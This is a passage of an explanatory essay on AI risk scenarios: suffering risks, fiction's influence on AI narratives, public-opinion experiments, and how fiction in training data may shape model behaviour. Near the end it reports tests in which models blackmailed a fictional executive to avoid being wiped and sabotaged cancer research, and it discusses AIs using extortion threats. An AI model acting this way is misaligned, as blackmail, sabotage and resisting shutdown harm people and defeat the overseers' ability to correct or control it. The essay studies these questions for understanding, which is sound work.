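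Suffering-focused writers do not conclude that they should oppose efforts to keep humanity alive. The Center on Long-Term Risk recommends cooperating with people who work to prevent extinction. Some measures, such as avoiding wars and arms races, help both to prevent extinction and to reduce suffering.

### Suffering as a by-product

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) calls an s-risk "incidental" when the suffering comes from an efficient way of doing something else. The closest precedent is factory farming, which makes meat cheap by keeping animals in miserable conditions. Farmers slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals in 2012. Baumann does not count factory farming as an s-risk, because an s-risk has to exceed present suffering by several orders of magnitude.

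A superintelligence could build huge numbers of simpler AI agents to work for it. Animals evolved to feel pain because it guides their behaviour, and something similar might be an efficient way to control these agents. A superintelligence indifferent to suffering would have no reason to look for a kinder design. Sotala and Gloor call agents that suffer in this way "suffering subroutines".

These workers might feel little happiness to offset their pain. Sotala and Gloor draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions prompt specific reactions, such as running away, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships. An AI that wanted to stay in control might find its workers' fear useful, but not their play.

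A superintelligence could also create victims through its research. To predict how people or rival AIs will behave, it might run simulations detailed enough to be conscious, then delete them. Bostrom calls this "mind crime". A simulation of the history of life on Earth could repeat hundreds of millions of years of animals starving and being eaten.

Even an AI designed to maximise happiness might accept such suffering. Bostrom once estimated that 10¹⁴ potential lives are lost for each second of delay in settling space. An AI that took this figure literally might send out colonising machines that suffer, because designing painless ones would take too long.

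Sotala and Gloor also give the opposing argument that people are "not evil, just lazy", and cause suffering mainly when it is the easiest way to get what they want. Machines reduced demand for forced labour, and meat grown from cells could reduce demand for factory farming. The argument is reassuring only if painless methods turn out to be easier. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed minds driven by "gradients of bliss", which would move from lesser to greater pleasure and never need pain. If such minds worked equally well, even an indifferent AI might have little reason to build minds that suffer.

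### Cruelty and threats

Baumann also describes "agential" s-risks, in which someone causes suffering on purpose. The motive might be sadism, hatred of another group or revenge. Advanced technology could greatly increase the harm one cruel person can do, for example by keeping prisoners alive indefinitely.

Sotala and Gloor consider a future in which the first superintelligence gives every living person a planet or galaxy to run without rules. If one owner in a million chose to torture conscious simulations, eight billion owners would include 8,000 torturers, each with enormous resources. A few rules about how owners may treat other minds would remove much of this danger, but somebody would need the power to enforce them.

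Threats could cause suffering without any cruelty. In a conflict between two powerful AI systems, only one of which cares about suffering, the indifferent AI could threaten to create billions of tormented minds unless its rival gives up territory. The threat works only because the rival cares. Giving in invites more threats, but if the rival refuses, the indifferent AI might carry out the threat to make later threats credible.

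Making an AI more compassionate could therefore expose it to blackmail. Sotala and Gloor discuss giving an AI a simple backup goal that takes over if its main goal fails a safety check. They warn against using "reduce suffering" as the backup goal when several superintelligences exist, because the others could exploit it. They recommend research in game theory and decision theory on how to make extortion unprofitable.

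Baumann also describes "natural" s-risks, such as wild animals suffering on many planets without anyone causing it. He considers these less worrying because there is no sign of life elsewhere and little reason to expect a vast new source of natural suffering.

### Near misses

An AI might also cause terrible suffering because its makers almost succeeded in giving it human values. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) imagines an AI that ranks possible futures using a complete description of what people value, V. A single error that changed V to −V would make the AI pursue the future that V ranks lowest. An AI built only to make paperclips would kill everyone, but it would not contain a description of human values that an error could reverse.

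Brian Tomasik's website Reducing Suffering uses the term "near miss" for an AI whose goals are almost what humans intended, but which causes more suffering than an AI with unrelated goals would. It compares this with an email from the 2016 US presidential election. An aide to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign, asked whether a message telling Podesta to change his password was real. A technician meant to reply that it was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", which did more harm than a meaningless reply would have, because hackers then got into Podesta's account.

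The essay calls the reversed sign a toy example, since error-correcting memory and independent checks should catch it. In its somewhat more realistic story, people ask an AI to fill space with happy minds, but it slightly misunderstands happiness and creates minds with severe depression or anxiety. These minds would suffer much less intensely than the victims of an AI designed to torment, but there could be astronomical numbers of them. Sotala and Gloor worry that an AI might learn human values correctly but give some of them too much weight. For example, opponents of anaesthesia for childbirth in Victorian London considered preventing "improper" dreams more important than relieving pain.

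Teaching an AI to minimise suffering could backfire if a near miss reversed the sign of its goal, making it maximise suffering instead. Suppose that by default the future will contain one millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An AI that minimises suffering could then prevent at most that millionth, while one with the reversed goal could create almost all the rest. Trying to teach the goal would therefore do more harm than good in expectation if the chance of reversal were greater than about one in a million. Reducing Suffering presents this as a simplistic calculation and leaves open whether the conclusion is right.

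Alignment research could likewise raise the risk before lowering it. With no research, AI would have nothing like human values, and with perfect research it would have exactly the right ones. The risk of a near miss, in which AI's values are almost right, is highest somewhere in between, and nobody knows whether current research has passed that point. But this argument only covers near misses. An AI with no human values might still torture simulated people if that were useful, while one that had learned most human values might at least avoid doing so.

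Yudkowsky considers designing an AI to rank some harmless, pointless event, such as a certain code appearing on a piece of paper, as the worst possible outcome. If the AI's goals were reversed, it would then only cover the universe in paper. He rejects this idea because the AI would notice that the event matters only because its goals mention it, and would leave it out of its successors' goals. He prefers early AI systems that carry out limited tasks and never receive a full description of human values. Trainers could give death and everything worse the same label, so that these systems never learned to tell them apart.

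That advice is hard to follow with language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including descriptions of torture and Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream". Developers can still avoid building a precise ranking of horrors into a system's goals, but they can't easily keep it from knowing what people fear. Yudkowsky thinks fates worse than death are much less likely than extinction, because most simple goals would lead an AI only to kill us.

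### Digital minds as victims

Artificial minds would probably be the main victims in most of these scenarios because of their numbers. Bostrom estimated that the energy of a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* adds that biology limits how long humans can live and how much joy they can feel, and that machine minds might not have these limits. Machine minds might also be able to feel more pain than humans can.

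Most scenarios leave artificial minds out of the losses they describe. The two endings of *AI 2027*, for example, differ mainly in what happens to humans. If the many copies of OpenBrain's AI systems could suffer, the ending in which humanity survives might still be a moral disaster. 80,000 Hours describes a "digital totalitarianism" in which a state denies rights to AI systems that deserve them and makes them suffer for national goals. Counting artificial minds could also make some scenarios look better. If the machines that replaced people in the economy were happy, their welfare would have some value, even though humans had lost control.

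Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a future society that builds structures more complex and intelligent than anything on Earth, but in which nothing is conscious. Bostrom calls it "a Disneyland with no children". According to the blog Slate Star Codex's reading, economic competition could remove consciousness because it is not the most productive way to organise a mind.

Nobody in this world suffers, and it scores 0 on Sotala and Gloor's scale, the same as extinction. It is bad because it lacks all the good lives that could have existed, which a classical utilitarian would consider an immense loss. Knutsson would not call it a disaster, just as he sees nothing bad about a lifeless planet.

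From the outside, Bostrom's empty world could look exactly like one full of suffering subroutines. Both would have busy factories and rapid growth, but they would differ in whether the machines feel anything.

### Could these futures happen?

Nobody has a reliable way to estimate the probability of an s-risk. 80,000 Hours considers it very likely that the future will contain some suffering, perhaps much more than Earth has seen, because it may contain many more individuals. But it guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction, partly because agents generally seek happiness and avoid suffering. It admits the guess is uncertain, since fewer than 50 people worldwide work specifically on reducing these risks.

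The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that many unlikely routes can add up. Ten independent routes, each with a 1 per cent chance, would give about a 9.6 per cent chance of at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰). But the routes are not fully independent, because many of them require machines that can suffer. If the chance that such machines are possible were 20 per cent, the chance of at least one of those routes occurring could not exceed 20 per cent, however many there were.

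Researchers have not settled whether machines can suffer. Sotala and Gloor explain that if simple algorithms can suffer, an indifferent AI would probably create vast numbers of victims by accident. If suffering requires something more specific, such as a certain kind of self-model, accidental victims would be rarer. This would affect the risk from threats and near misses less, because in those cases the AI might be trying to create conscious minds.

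Indifferent processes could also produce happiness by accident. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, argued in 2012 that a future civilisation might devote resources to producing as much pleasure, or as much suffering, as possible per unit of energy. The pleasure and suffering produced this way could outweigh all other experience, so even a slight general preference for pleasure would make the total positive. The argument assumes that intense pleasure takes as little energy to produce as intense suffering. It makes a future with more suffering than happiness less likely, but a mostly happy future could still contain astronomical suffering.

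The Center accepts that, if happiness and suffering count equally, the probability-weighted average future contains more happiness than suffering. But most of that happiness comes from a few unlikely futures, so a middling future is less likely to be good on balance. Some leading effective altruists, members of a movement to do the most good with limited resources, privately put the ratio of happiness to suffering at a million to one. The Center considers this overconfident because so extreme a figure leaves little room for unforeseen developments, and because people tend to avoid thinking about horrible possibilities.

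The uncertainty also affects how much attention extinction should get. Under Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, people who want to help humanity should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that this would be the right thing to focus on exclusively if likely futures were either extremely good or nearly worthless, but that people can also improve the long-term future in other ways. S-risks strengthen that objection, since two futures that both count as existential catastrophes could differ enormously in how much suffering they contain.

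## Which images and plots come from fiction?

Fiction writers imagined many of these futures before AI research began in the 1950s. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, artificial workers exterminate humanity, and in E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", people die because they can't live without the machine that looks after them. A scenario can resemble a story without coming from it, though, because people who think about the same danger often reach similar conclusions.

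### Influence or likeness?

Three famous dystopias show how hard it can be to tell where an image or plot came from. Yevgeny Zamyatin finished *We* in about 1921. Its characters have numbers instead of names and live in glass buildings, where the police can always see them. George Orwell learned of the book in 1944, when he was already making notes for a similar one. He reviewed it in 1946 and published *Nineteen Eighty-Four* three years later. Orwell also thought that Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) must owe something to *We*, but Huxley said he had not read it. There is good evidence that Zamyatin influenced Orwell, but the resemblance between *Brave New World* and *We* may be a coincidence.

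Evidence that an AI scenario draws on fiction can come from its author, who might name a story, borrow a distinctive term from it or say that it shaped their thinking. The mathematician Alan Turing cited Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) in a 1951 lecture when he said that machines would probably take control eventually. In the novel, a country destroys its machines because a scholar has argued that they are evolving and will come to dominate people.

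Some claims of influence have less evidence to support them. *From human to posthuman bias* matches well-known stories with later technologies. For example, it pairs Philip K. Dick's story about police who stop crimes before they happen with software that predicts crime. Such a list doesn't show that the software's developers took anything from Dick, or how many stories matched no later technology.

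*Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (Dillon, 2022) reports that claims of direct influence from fiction are very rare and often turn out to be untrue or less clear-cut than they seem. People often say that Arthur C. Clarke's fiction inspired the communications satellite, but Clarke proposed it in a letter to the magazine *Wireless World*. One of his stories did lead the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky to spend six months trying and failing to design a space elevator.

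Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard also interviewed 20 AI researchers in Britain about their reading. Fiction had mostly influenced them indirectly, by drawing them into the field, giving them shared references or helping them think about ethics and future societies. One said that William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* had made the team want a "cooler interface" but had not supplied their research ideas. The study was a small pilot and relied on researchers' own accounts, so it can't show how common such influence is.

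### Revolt and dependence

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* points out that the play's robots are biological workers made in a factory. Their revolt follows a pattern familiar from *Frankenstein* and Jewish legends about golems. Governments buy the robots as soldiers, and people stop having children. The robots eventually kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands.

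In *AI 2027*, people also hand over their work and armies before the machines kill them, but the machines' motive is different. Čapek's robots despise humans as parasites, while Consensus-1, the AI that kills almost everyone in *AI 2027*, has no grudge. It wants the space that people occupy, so treating it more kindly would not help. *R.U.R.* is closer to Critch's production web in its account of why the factory kept making robots. One of its managers explains that the whole world wanted robots and the company merely followed demand. Similar economic reasoning is enough to explain these likenesses.

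In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground rooms and talk through screens, while a worldwide Machine supplies their food and air. They come to worship it, and nobody understands the whole of it any more. When it begins to fail, they get used to each fault until it stops completely and they die. Forster called the story a reaction to one of the utopias in H. G. Wells's fiction.

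Forster's story resembles gradual disempowerment in its account of dependence, but his Machine breaks down, while the institutions that Kulveit and colleagues describe keep working and stop serving people. Spare parts and repair skills might have saved Forster's characters, but would do little for people in an economy that no longer needed them. The Machine's breakdown is more like the blackout in Kasirzadeh's scenario, where years of smaller harms have made recovery difficult.

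*Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) finds a similar decline in *Erewhon* and in "The Machine", a 1935 story by John W. Campbell. On Campbell's distant planet, a machine designed to build better versions of itself ends up meeting all the inhabitants' needs. They lose their intelligence and their ability to look after themselves, and treat the machine as a god. The machine decides its presence is harming them and leaves. This happy ending requires a machine that cares about people's independence, and writers on misalignment say nobody knows how to guarantee that.

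### Surveillance, pleasure and protection

In *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, every member of the ruling Party has a telescreen at home that can watch and listen. They never know when the police are watching, so they have to act as if they are always being watched. The Party leaves most of the population, the "proles", largely unwatched. AI could make it practical to watch everyone all the time. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei warns that a government could record conversations in public places and use AI to work out the loyalties of most citizens.

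Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* has influenced this kind of scenario. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, names the novel when he describes a world divided among several AI-powered autocracies, none able to defeat the others. Caplan used the same part of the book.

The government in *Brave New World* has less need to rule by fear. It breeds people for particular jobs, trains them from infancy to enjoy their lives and supplies a pleasant drug called soma. In the most similar modern scenarios, companies use AI to please and steer people. Amodei imagines an AI that tells someone what to do at every moment, which might produce a good life without freedom or pride in achievement.

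The society in Huxley's *Brave New World* has planners. One of them, Mustapha Mond, explains that the government could easily shorten the working day but that an experiment with more leisure made people restless. In scenarios of diffuse manipulation and gradual disempowerment, nobody has the power to make such a decision for all of society.

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) is about protection that goes too far. Robots arrive with the directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They ban dangerous activities, including driving and woodwork, then drug unhappy people and operate on the brains of those who resist. The main character ends the story sitting with folded hands because he has nothing left to do. Williamson later said he had been thinking about the atomic bomb and about inventions that do harm despite good intentions.

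The plot resembles the benevolent dictator scenario in Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and is an early example of a near miss. The robots' goal is close to what people want, but it doesn't limit how much freedom they may sacrifice for safety. Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, which require robots to protect and obey people, have the same weakness, and many of his plots depend on it. Even so, the US Navy cited the laws in a 100-page report. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, the literary scholar Kanta Dihal calls this "slightly terrifying" because the laws are a storytelling device.

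### Machine cruelty

In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), the war computers of three great powers merge into one mind, AM. It kills everyone except five people, whom it tortures for more than a century. AM hates humans because they gave it a mind but no way to do anything satisfying with it.

Baumann would call AM's torture of its five captives an agential s-risk, because AM causes the suffering on purpose. The merger of computers that creates AM resembles the secret alliance between the American and Chinese AIs in *AI 2027*, but the resemblance is too general to be evidence of borrowing. Researchers who study s-risks also worry about suffering that results from threats or indifference, and about billions of artificial victims, who would be much harder to dramatise than five people.

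### Hopes that turn into fears

In *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal looked for the wishes behind such plots. They surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works, concentrating on stories from the English-speaking West. The works were not a random sample, so the study is better at identifying themes than at measuring how common each is.

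Cave and Dihal found four hopes for AI, each with a matching fear of what will happen if people lose control of it. Someone who hopes AI will free them from work, for example, may fear ending up with no job and no income.

Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots*, then tested how familiar the eight ideas were in a survey of 1,078 people in the UK.

| Hope | Matching fear | Had heard of the hope / the fear | Felt concerned about the hope / the fear |
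|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality: AI medicine lets people live forever | Inhumanity: people become more machine than human | 19% / 13% | 21% / 38% |
| Ease: AI does tasks people dislike | Obsolescence: AI replaces people | 53% / 55% | 13% / 51% |
| Gratification: AI is the perfect friend | Alienation: people prefer AI to one another | 16% / 20% | 30% / 51% |
| Dominance: AI provides smarter weapons | Uprising: AI becomes more powerful than people | 30% / 44% | 34% / 45% |

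Only immortality and ease excited more people than they worried. Twice as many people were concerned about smarter weapons as were excited, even though Cave and Dihal count dominance as a hope. In their scheme, this hope becomes a fear when the weapons turn on their owners. But the owners' enemies have reason to be afraid even while the weapons are under the owners' control, and so do the owners' own citizens if the owners are planning a coup.

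The survey also suggests that robot rebellion is less central to the public's picture of AI than specialists assume. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought people would probably associate AI with an uprising like the one in *The Terminator*. But in Britain, more people had heard that AI would replace them than that it would overpower them. The researchers admit that this comparison is flawed because their description of obsolescence mentioned friendships as well as jobs, so it overlapped with alienation.

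Of the 622 people who explained AI in their own words, a quarter mentioned robots but only 14 mentioned fiction. Most of the titles they named were films, most often Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*. Others may have absorbed ideas from films without naming them. It would take an experiment to find out whether the films changed people's beliefs.

### Stories from other traditions

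Cave and Dihal's later collection, *Imagining AI* (2023), covers stories and ideas about intelligent machines from around the world, including China, Japan, India, Africa and Latin America. Bing Song's chapter argues that Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist thought places humans within nature instead of above it, so the idea of machines surpassing people causes less alarm. Jason Edward Lewis draws on Indigenous traditions in which non-human things can be relatives to whom people have obligations, which offers an alternative to treating a machine as a slave or a rival.

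An old tale in the Chinese Daoist text *Liezi* features a disobedient machine but ends happily. A craftsman presents King Mu with a singing, dancing figure, which winks at the king's concubines but never threatens anyone's life. The furious king wants to execute the craftsman, who quickly takes the figure apart to prove that it is made of leather, wood and glue. The king is delighted by his skill.

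National generalisations can mislead too. Hirofumi Katsuno and Daniel White's chapter on Japanese "robots with heart" examines how engineers and companies use the claim that Japan has a special relationship with robots. Some of the standard plots in English also came from other languages. Čapek was Czech, and Zamyatin wrote *We* in Russian, although Soviet censors kept it from Russian readers for decades. If Song is right that traditions differ in how alarming they find the same machine, some of the dread in the usual scenarios comes from assumptions about human status, though an engineered pandemic would be just as deadly without those assumptions.

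### Orwell, Huxley or Kafka?

The choice of story can affect which dangers people prepare for. In *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985), the media critic Neil Postman argued that Americans were watching for Orwell's dystopia, in which governments ban books, while they were entering Huxley's, in which nobody wants to read them.

Postman's evidence was television, which presented politics, religion and news as entertainment, in pieces too short for an argument. In 1854, by contrast, an audience in Illinois listened to Stephen Douglas for three hours, went home for dinner at Abraham Lincoln's suggestion, and came back for several hours more. The change required no censorship. A constitution that protects free speech is a good defence against a government that bans books, but it doesn't help people who have lost the habit of following an argument.

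Postman was right that a society can lose the ability to govern itself without becoming a police state. But he presented the two novels as alternatives, and a government can use both methods. China has a huge entertainment industry, and the Chinese police forces that Beraja and colleagues studied bought facial recognition. Huxley's novel also doesn't fully match television, because nobody planned the effects that Postman complained about.

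In *Privacy and Power* (2001), the law professor Daniel Solove argued that lawyers relied too heavily on the image of Orwell's Big Brother when they discussed computer databases. The image explains why people who know someone is watching them might be afraid to speak, but it is less helpful for understanding databases of addresses and purchases, which few people feel a need to hide.

Solove proposed Franz Kafka's *The Trial* (1925) instead. Josef K. is arrested one morning, never learns the charge, can't find out what the court knows about him, and is eventually executed. The officials who handle his case have no particular interest in him. For Solove, the comparable harm from databases is people's powerlessness when organisations make important decisions about them using information that the people affected can't see or correct.

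Suppose a bank's computer refuses someone a loan because it has confused them with another customer. They need to find out why the bank refused, correct the record and appeal to someone who can change the decision, which are the remedies for Kafka's world. Secrecy would not have protected this person, who may have nothing to hide and no enemy at the bank. Limits on what the bank or the state may collect would protect people from Orwell's world.

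Kafka's image suits AI systems that make decisions about welfare, policing or jobs, and the rights infringement in Kasirzadeh's scenario is partly of this kind. It also describes what dealing with the state might be like after gradual disempowerment, when the law has become too complicated for citizens to follow. It is a poor guide to a coup, in which someone clearly wants power, so Orwell is more useful there.

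### Do fears of AI describe corporations?

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) thinks that technology executives who fear superintelligence are describing their own companies, and so have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI whose task is to pick strawberries, and which keeps improving itself until it destroys civilisation to cover the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang says this sounds plausible to technologists because they are used to companies that pursue growth with the same disregard for everything else.

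The British novelist Charles Stross made a similar comparison in a 2017 talk, *Dude you broke the Future*. In a passage that the economist Brad DeLong reposted in *Dude, you broke the future!* (2018), Stross calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs" and dates their invention to between 1553 and 1844. He uses their history as a guide to how other artificial intelligences might behave. Boing Boing (2017) reported that he also thinks executives are projecting onto computers their fear of the businesses they nominally control.

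Scott Alexander, who later helped to write *AI 2027*, replied to Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). He agrees that companies and superintelligent AI could both pursue a simple goal and ignore everything else people value. Facebook's employees know that friendship matters, for instance, but the company has little incentive to act on that knowledge. But he argues that this similarity doesn't make AI less dangerous, just as the resemblance between fusion power plants and stars doesn't make the plants impossible.

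Alexander also objects to the psychological explanation because a clever enough critic can find a hidden motive behind any belief. For example, one could say that physicists invented black holes because famous physicists suck in all the research money. The explanation also fits the history poorly, since Bostrom, who was at Oxford, and Yudkowsky developed the argument before technology executives took it up.

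Several of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, since Chiang wanted to warn about the dangers of capitalism. That is a fair reading of much of the essay. But Chiang also argued that the idea of superintelligence is so vague that it might equally be a kindly genie or a mathematician who proves useless theorems all day. One reader replied that if it could take a billion forms, there is little reason to assume that most would be safe. Another pointed out that one harmless AI would not stop somebody else from building a dangerous one.

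Stross's version holds up better because it doesn't depend on what executives secretly feel, but it has two weaknesses. First, corporations are not alone in pursuing narrow goals, since politicians chase votes and armies chase military advantage. Second, a corporation consists of people, who can resign, leak documents or refuse an order, and it moves slowly enough for legislators to respond, as they eventually did to child labour. An AI system that replaced the employees would remove the check they provide, and might move too fast for legislators. The comparison therefore gives reason to worry about both corporations and AI, especially about companies run by AI.

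Chiang has since made the broader claim that most fears about technology are really about "how capitalism will use technology against us", as quoted in NDIAS's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. This fits the layoffs in the Citrini memo and the neglected citizens of *The Intelligence Curse*, but it fits less well with scenarios in which a government laboratory loses control of a misaligned system, or with a dictator who doesn't answer to shareholders.

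### The case against reasoning from stories

Yudkowsky objects to using films and novels as starting points for thinking about AI. According to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*, he coined the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk. He set out the argument four years later in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*.

Some of the distortion comes from what makes a good plot. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning, because they would be no fun to watch. Audiences want a long struggle that people might win. Correcting for this would not be enough, because even a careful novelist has to choose one course of events. A forecaster has to assign probabilities to several, which would make a story impossible to follow. Yudkowsky gives the example of a hero who boards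 an alien ship with a 30 per cent probability of carrying a titanium sword, 20 per cent a crowbar and 45 per cent a black discus.

A vivid story also makes people consider a scenario before they have evidence for singling it out. Yudkowsky compares the future in *The Matrix*, where machines keep humans in capsules, to a claim that takes 100 bits of information to specify, which is like picking one of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) equally likely possibilities. Each bit of evidence halves the number that remain, so it takes 98 bits to narrow them to four and two more to identify the right one. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to find a possibility that deserves attention, and someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has gathered none of it.

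A film can mislead people even if they don't believe it. Nobody hid in a shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. But when Yudkowsky suggested building a very smart AI, people asked whether that hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the film's events had happened on another planet. He admits to making a similar mistake. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants, he replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about a person who did not exist.

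His argument rules out fiction as evidence, but fiction has other uses. Dillon values it as a way to explore a possible society in detail, and a story can also draw attention to a flaw in an idea. Williamson's robots show that an order to keep people safe could permit drugging them. Anyone can check that by thinking about the order, whether or not such robots will ever exist. Ellison's story says that the computer AM hates its makers, but it gives no comparable argument that a computer would come to do so.

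The same distinction applies to scenario forecasts, which also follow one or two courses of events out of many possible ones. *AI 2027* gives reasons for many of its steps, and readers can examine those reasons separately from the plot, which adds no support for the forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares also tell an invented story, about an AI called Sable, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but they offer it as an illustration and rest their case on the general argument.

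Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices on AI risk became the most prominent, using language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and demanding extreme measures without enough evidence. He thinks this provoked a backlash, so by 2025 and 2026 politicians cared more about AI's opportunities than its risks. He criticises prophecies of salvation for the same reason.

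AI researchers have long used the language of myth and magic about their own work. *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence* opens with a 1976 remark by the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who wrote that his colleagues were so sure robots were coming that they tried to hurry them along with "magic incantations".

Amodei's own essay refers often to science fiction. It begins with a scene from the film *Contact* and names its section on disobedient AI after a line spoken by HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The section on jobs takes its title from *Player Piano*, Kurt Vonnegut's novel about automation. Amodei also says he could invent dozens of unhealthy futures with the creator of the television series *Black Mirror*. In practice, he accepts references to fiction and objects only to drama that replaces evidence. He writes that a backlash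 was clearly inevitable, but he offers no data showing that alarming language caused it. Commercial interests and rivalry with China could also explain why governments turned towards AI's opportunities.

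## Do these stories change what people believe and how AI systems behave?

A scenario can have effects whether or not it is accurate. People who hear that AI may kill everyone might worry less about the harm it does now. Developers also train language models on text that includes such scenarios and decades of fiction about murderous computers, so the models might learn to behave like the machines in the stories. Researchers have tested both possibilities.

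### Do extinction warnings distract people?

In 2023, an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and discuss AI's present risks instead. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about risk assessment in public debate, quotes the editorial's complaint that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The underlying claim is that attention to extinction takes attention away from problems such as biased decisions and misinformation, which researchers call the distraction hypothesis. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that Tegmark and Bostrom tell wonderful stories that make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

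Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction hypothesis in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Participants in the first and third experiments were American, and the second had equal numbers of Americans and Britons. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about either existential risks, immediate harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

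Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how reading about existential risks changed the ratings.

| What people rated | First measurement | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
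| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |

These significance levels account for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, so at the usual 5 per cent threshold, three or four would appear to be supported by chance even if the headlines had no effect (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5).

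The warnings made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe, with no consistent sign that they worried less about anything else. The only result that suggested distraction, the fall of 0.42, did not recur in the larger June study, although that study included no Britons. Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

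The experiments are weaker evidence about institutions. A survey participant can rate both kinds of risk highly, but a parliament can't spend the same week on two bills, and critics of extinction stories are partly worried about money and legislative time. The experiments also measured opinions just after people read a few headlines. A film or a long scenario might have a larger effect, and any effect might fade within months, as the effects of persuasive chatbots do. In a University of Zurich press release, Gilardi says public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". The experiments show that such a debate is possible, because individuals can worry about both kinds of risk, but they can't show that governments will act on both.

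### Do the warnings lead to action?

People can worry about AI without doing anything about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, find it hard to picture exponential growth, and see no connection between the story and their own lives. Public concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

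If the finding that extinction scenarios move few people to act is correct, the scenarios can't divert much action from other causes, which is another problem for the distraction hypothesis. The finding also weakens the case for publishing them to build public support. They might still influence officials and researchers, a much smaller audience with more power over AI.

Some researchers have tried to reach that audience with demonstrations. In a test designed at Anthropic, an AI system with access to a company's emails learns that an executive called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes threatened to expose him. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying the exercise was meant to give policymakers something "visceral" that would make the risk of misalignment feel real. Kyle and his company were fictional, which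 turned out to be relevant to why the models behaved as they did.

### How could a model learn to act like a fictional villain?

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, which includes novels, film summaries and research papers about deceptive AI. Post-training then turns the model into a helpful assistant.

A model that has only been through pretraining continues text in the way its training makes most likely. Suppose someone tells it that it is an AI assistant and that its owners plan to switch it off. If the AI characters in its training text usually fight back at this point, fighting back is a likely continuation, even if the model doesn't hate anyone or believe the stories. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for cases in which training on stories about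 misaligned AI makes a model less aligned.

Post-training should replace these habits, but it covers only some situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think this is the main reason Claude 4 resorted to blackmail in a test. Nearly all of its safety training consisted of ordinary chats, but in the test it was acting on its own and sending emails. Kutasov and colleagues believe the model treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters, most likely from science fiction.

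Researchers have some evidence that science fiction in training data may contribute to AI misbehaviour. In a test that gives an AI a chance to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name. This suggests that the model was partly playing a character and that its safety training was tied to the character called Claude. But it still misbehaved fairly often under its own name. The researchers also didn't remove science fiction from the training data to see whether the behaviour went away, so the link to fiction in particular is an informed guess.

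The problem could grow as models improve. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports a concern from Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, about models that begin to classify themselves as superhuman AI. Superhuman machines in human writing behave much worse than ordinary ones, so such a model would have worse examples to draw on.

### An experiment with good and bad AI characters

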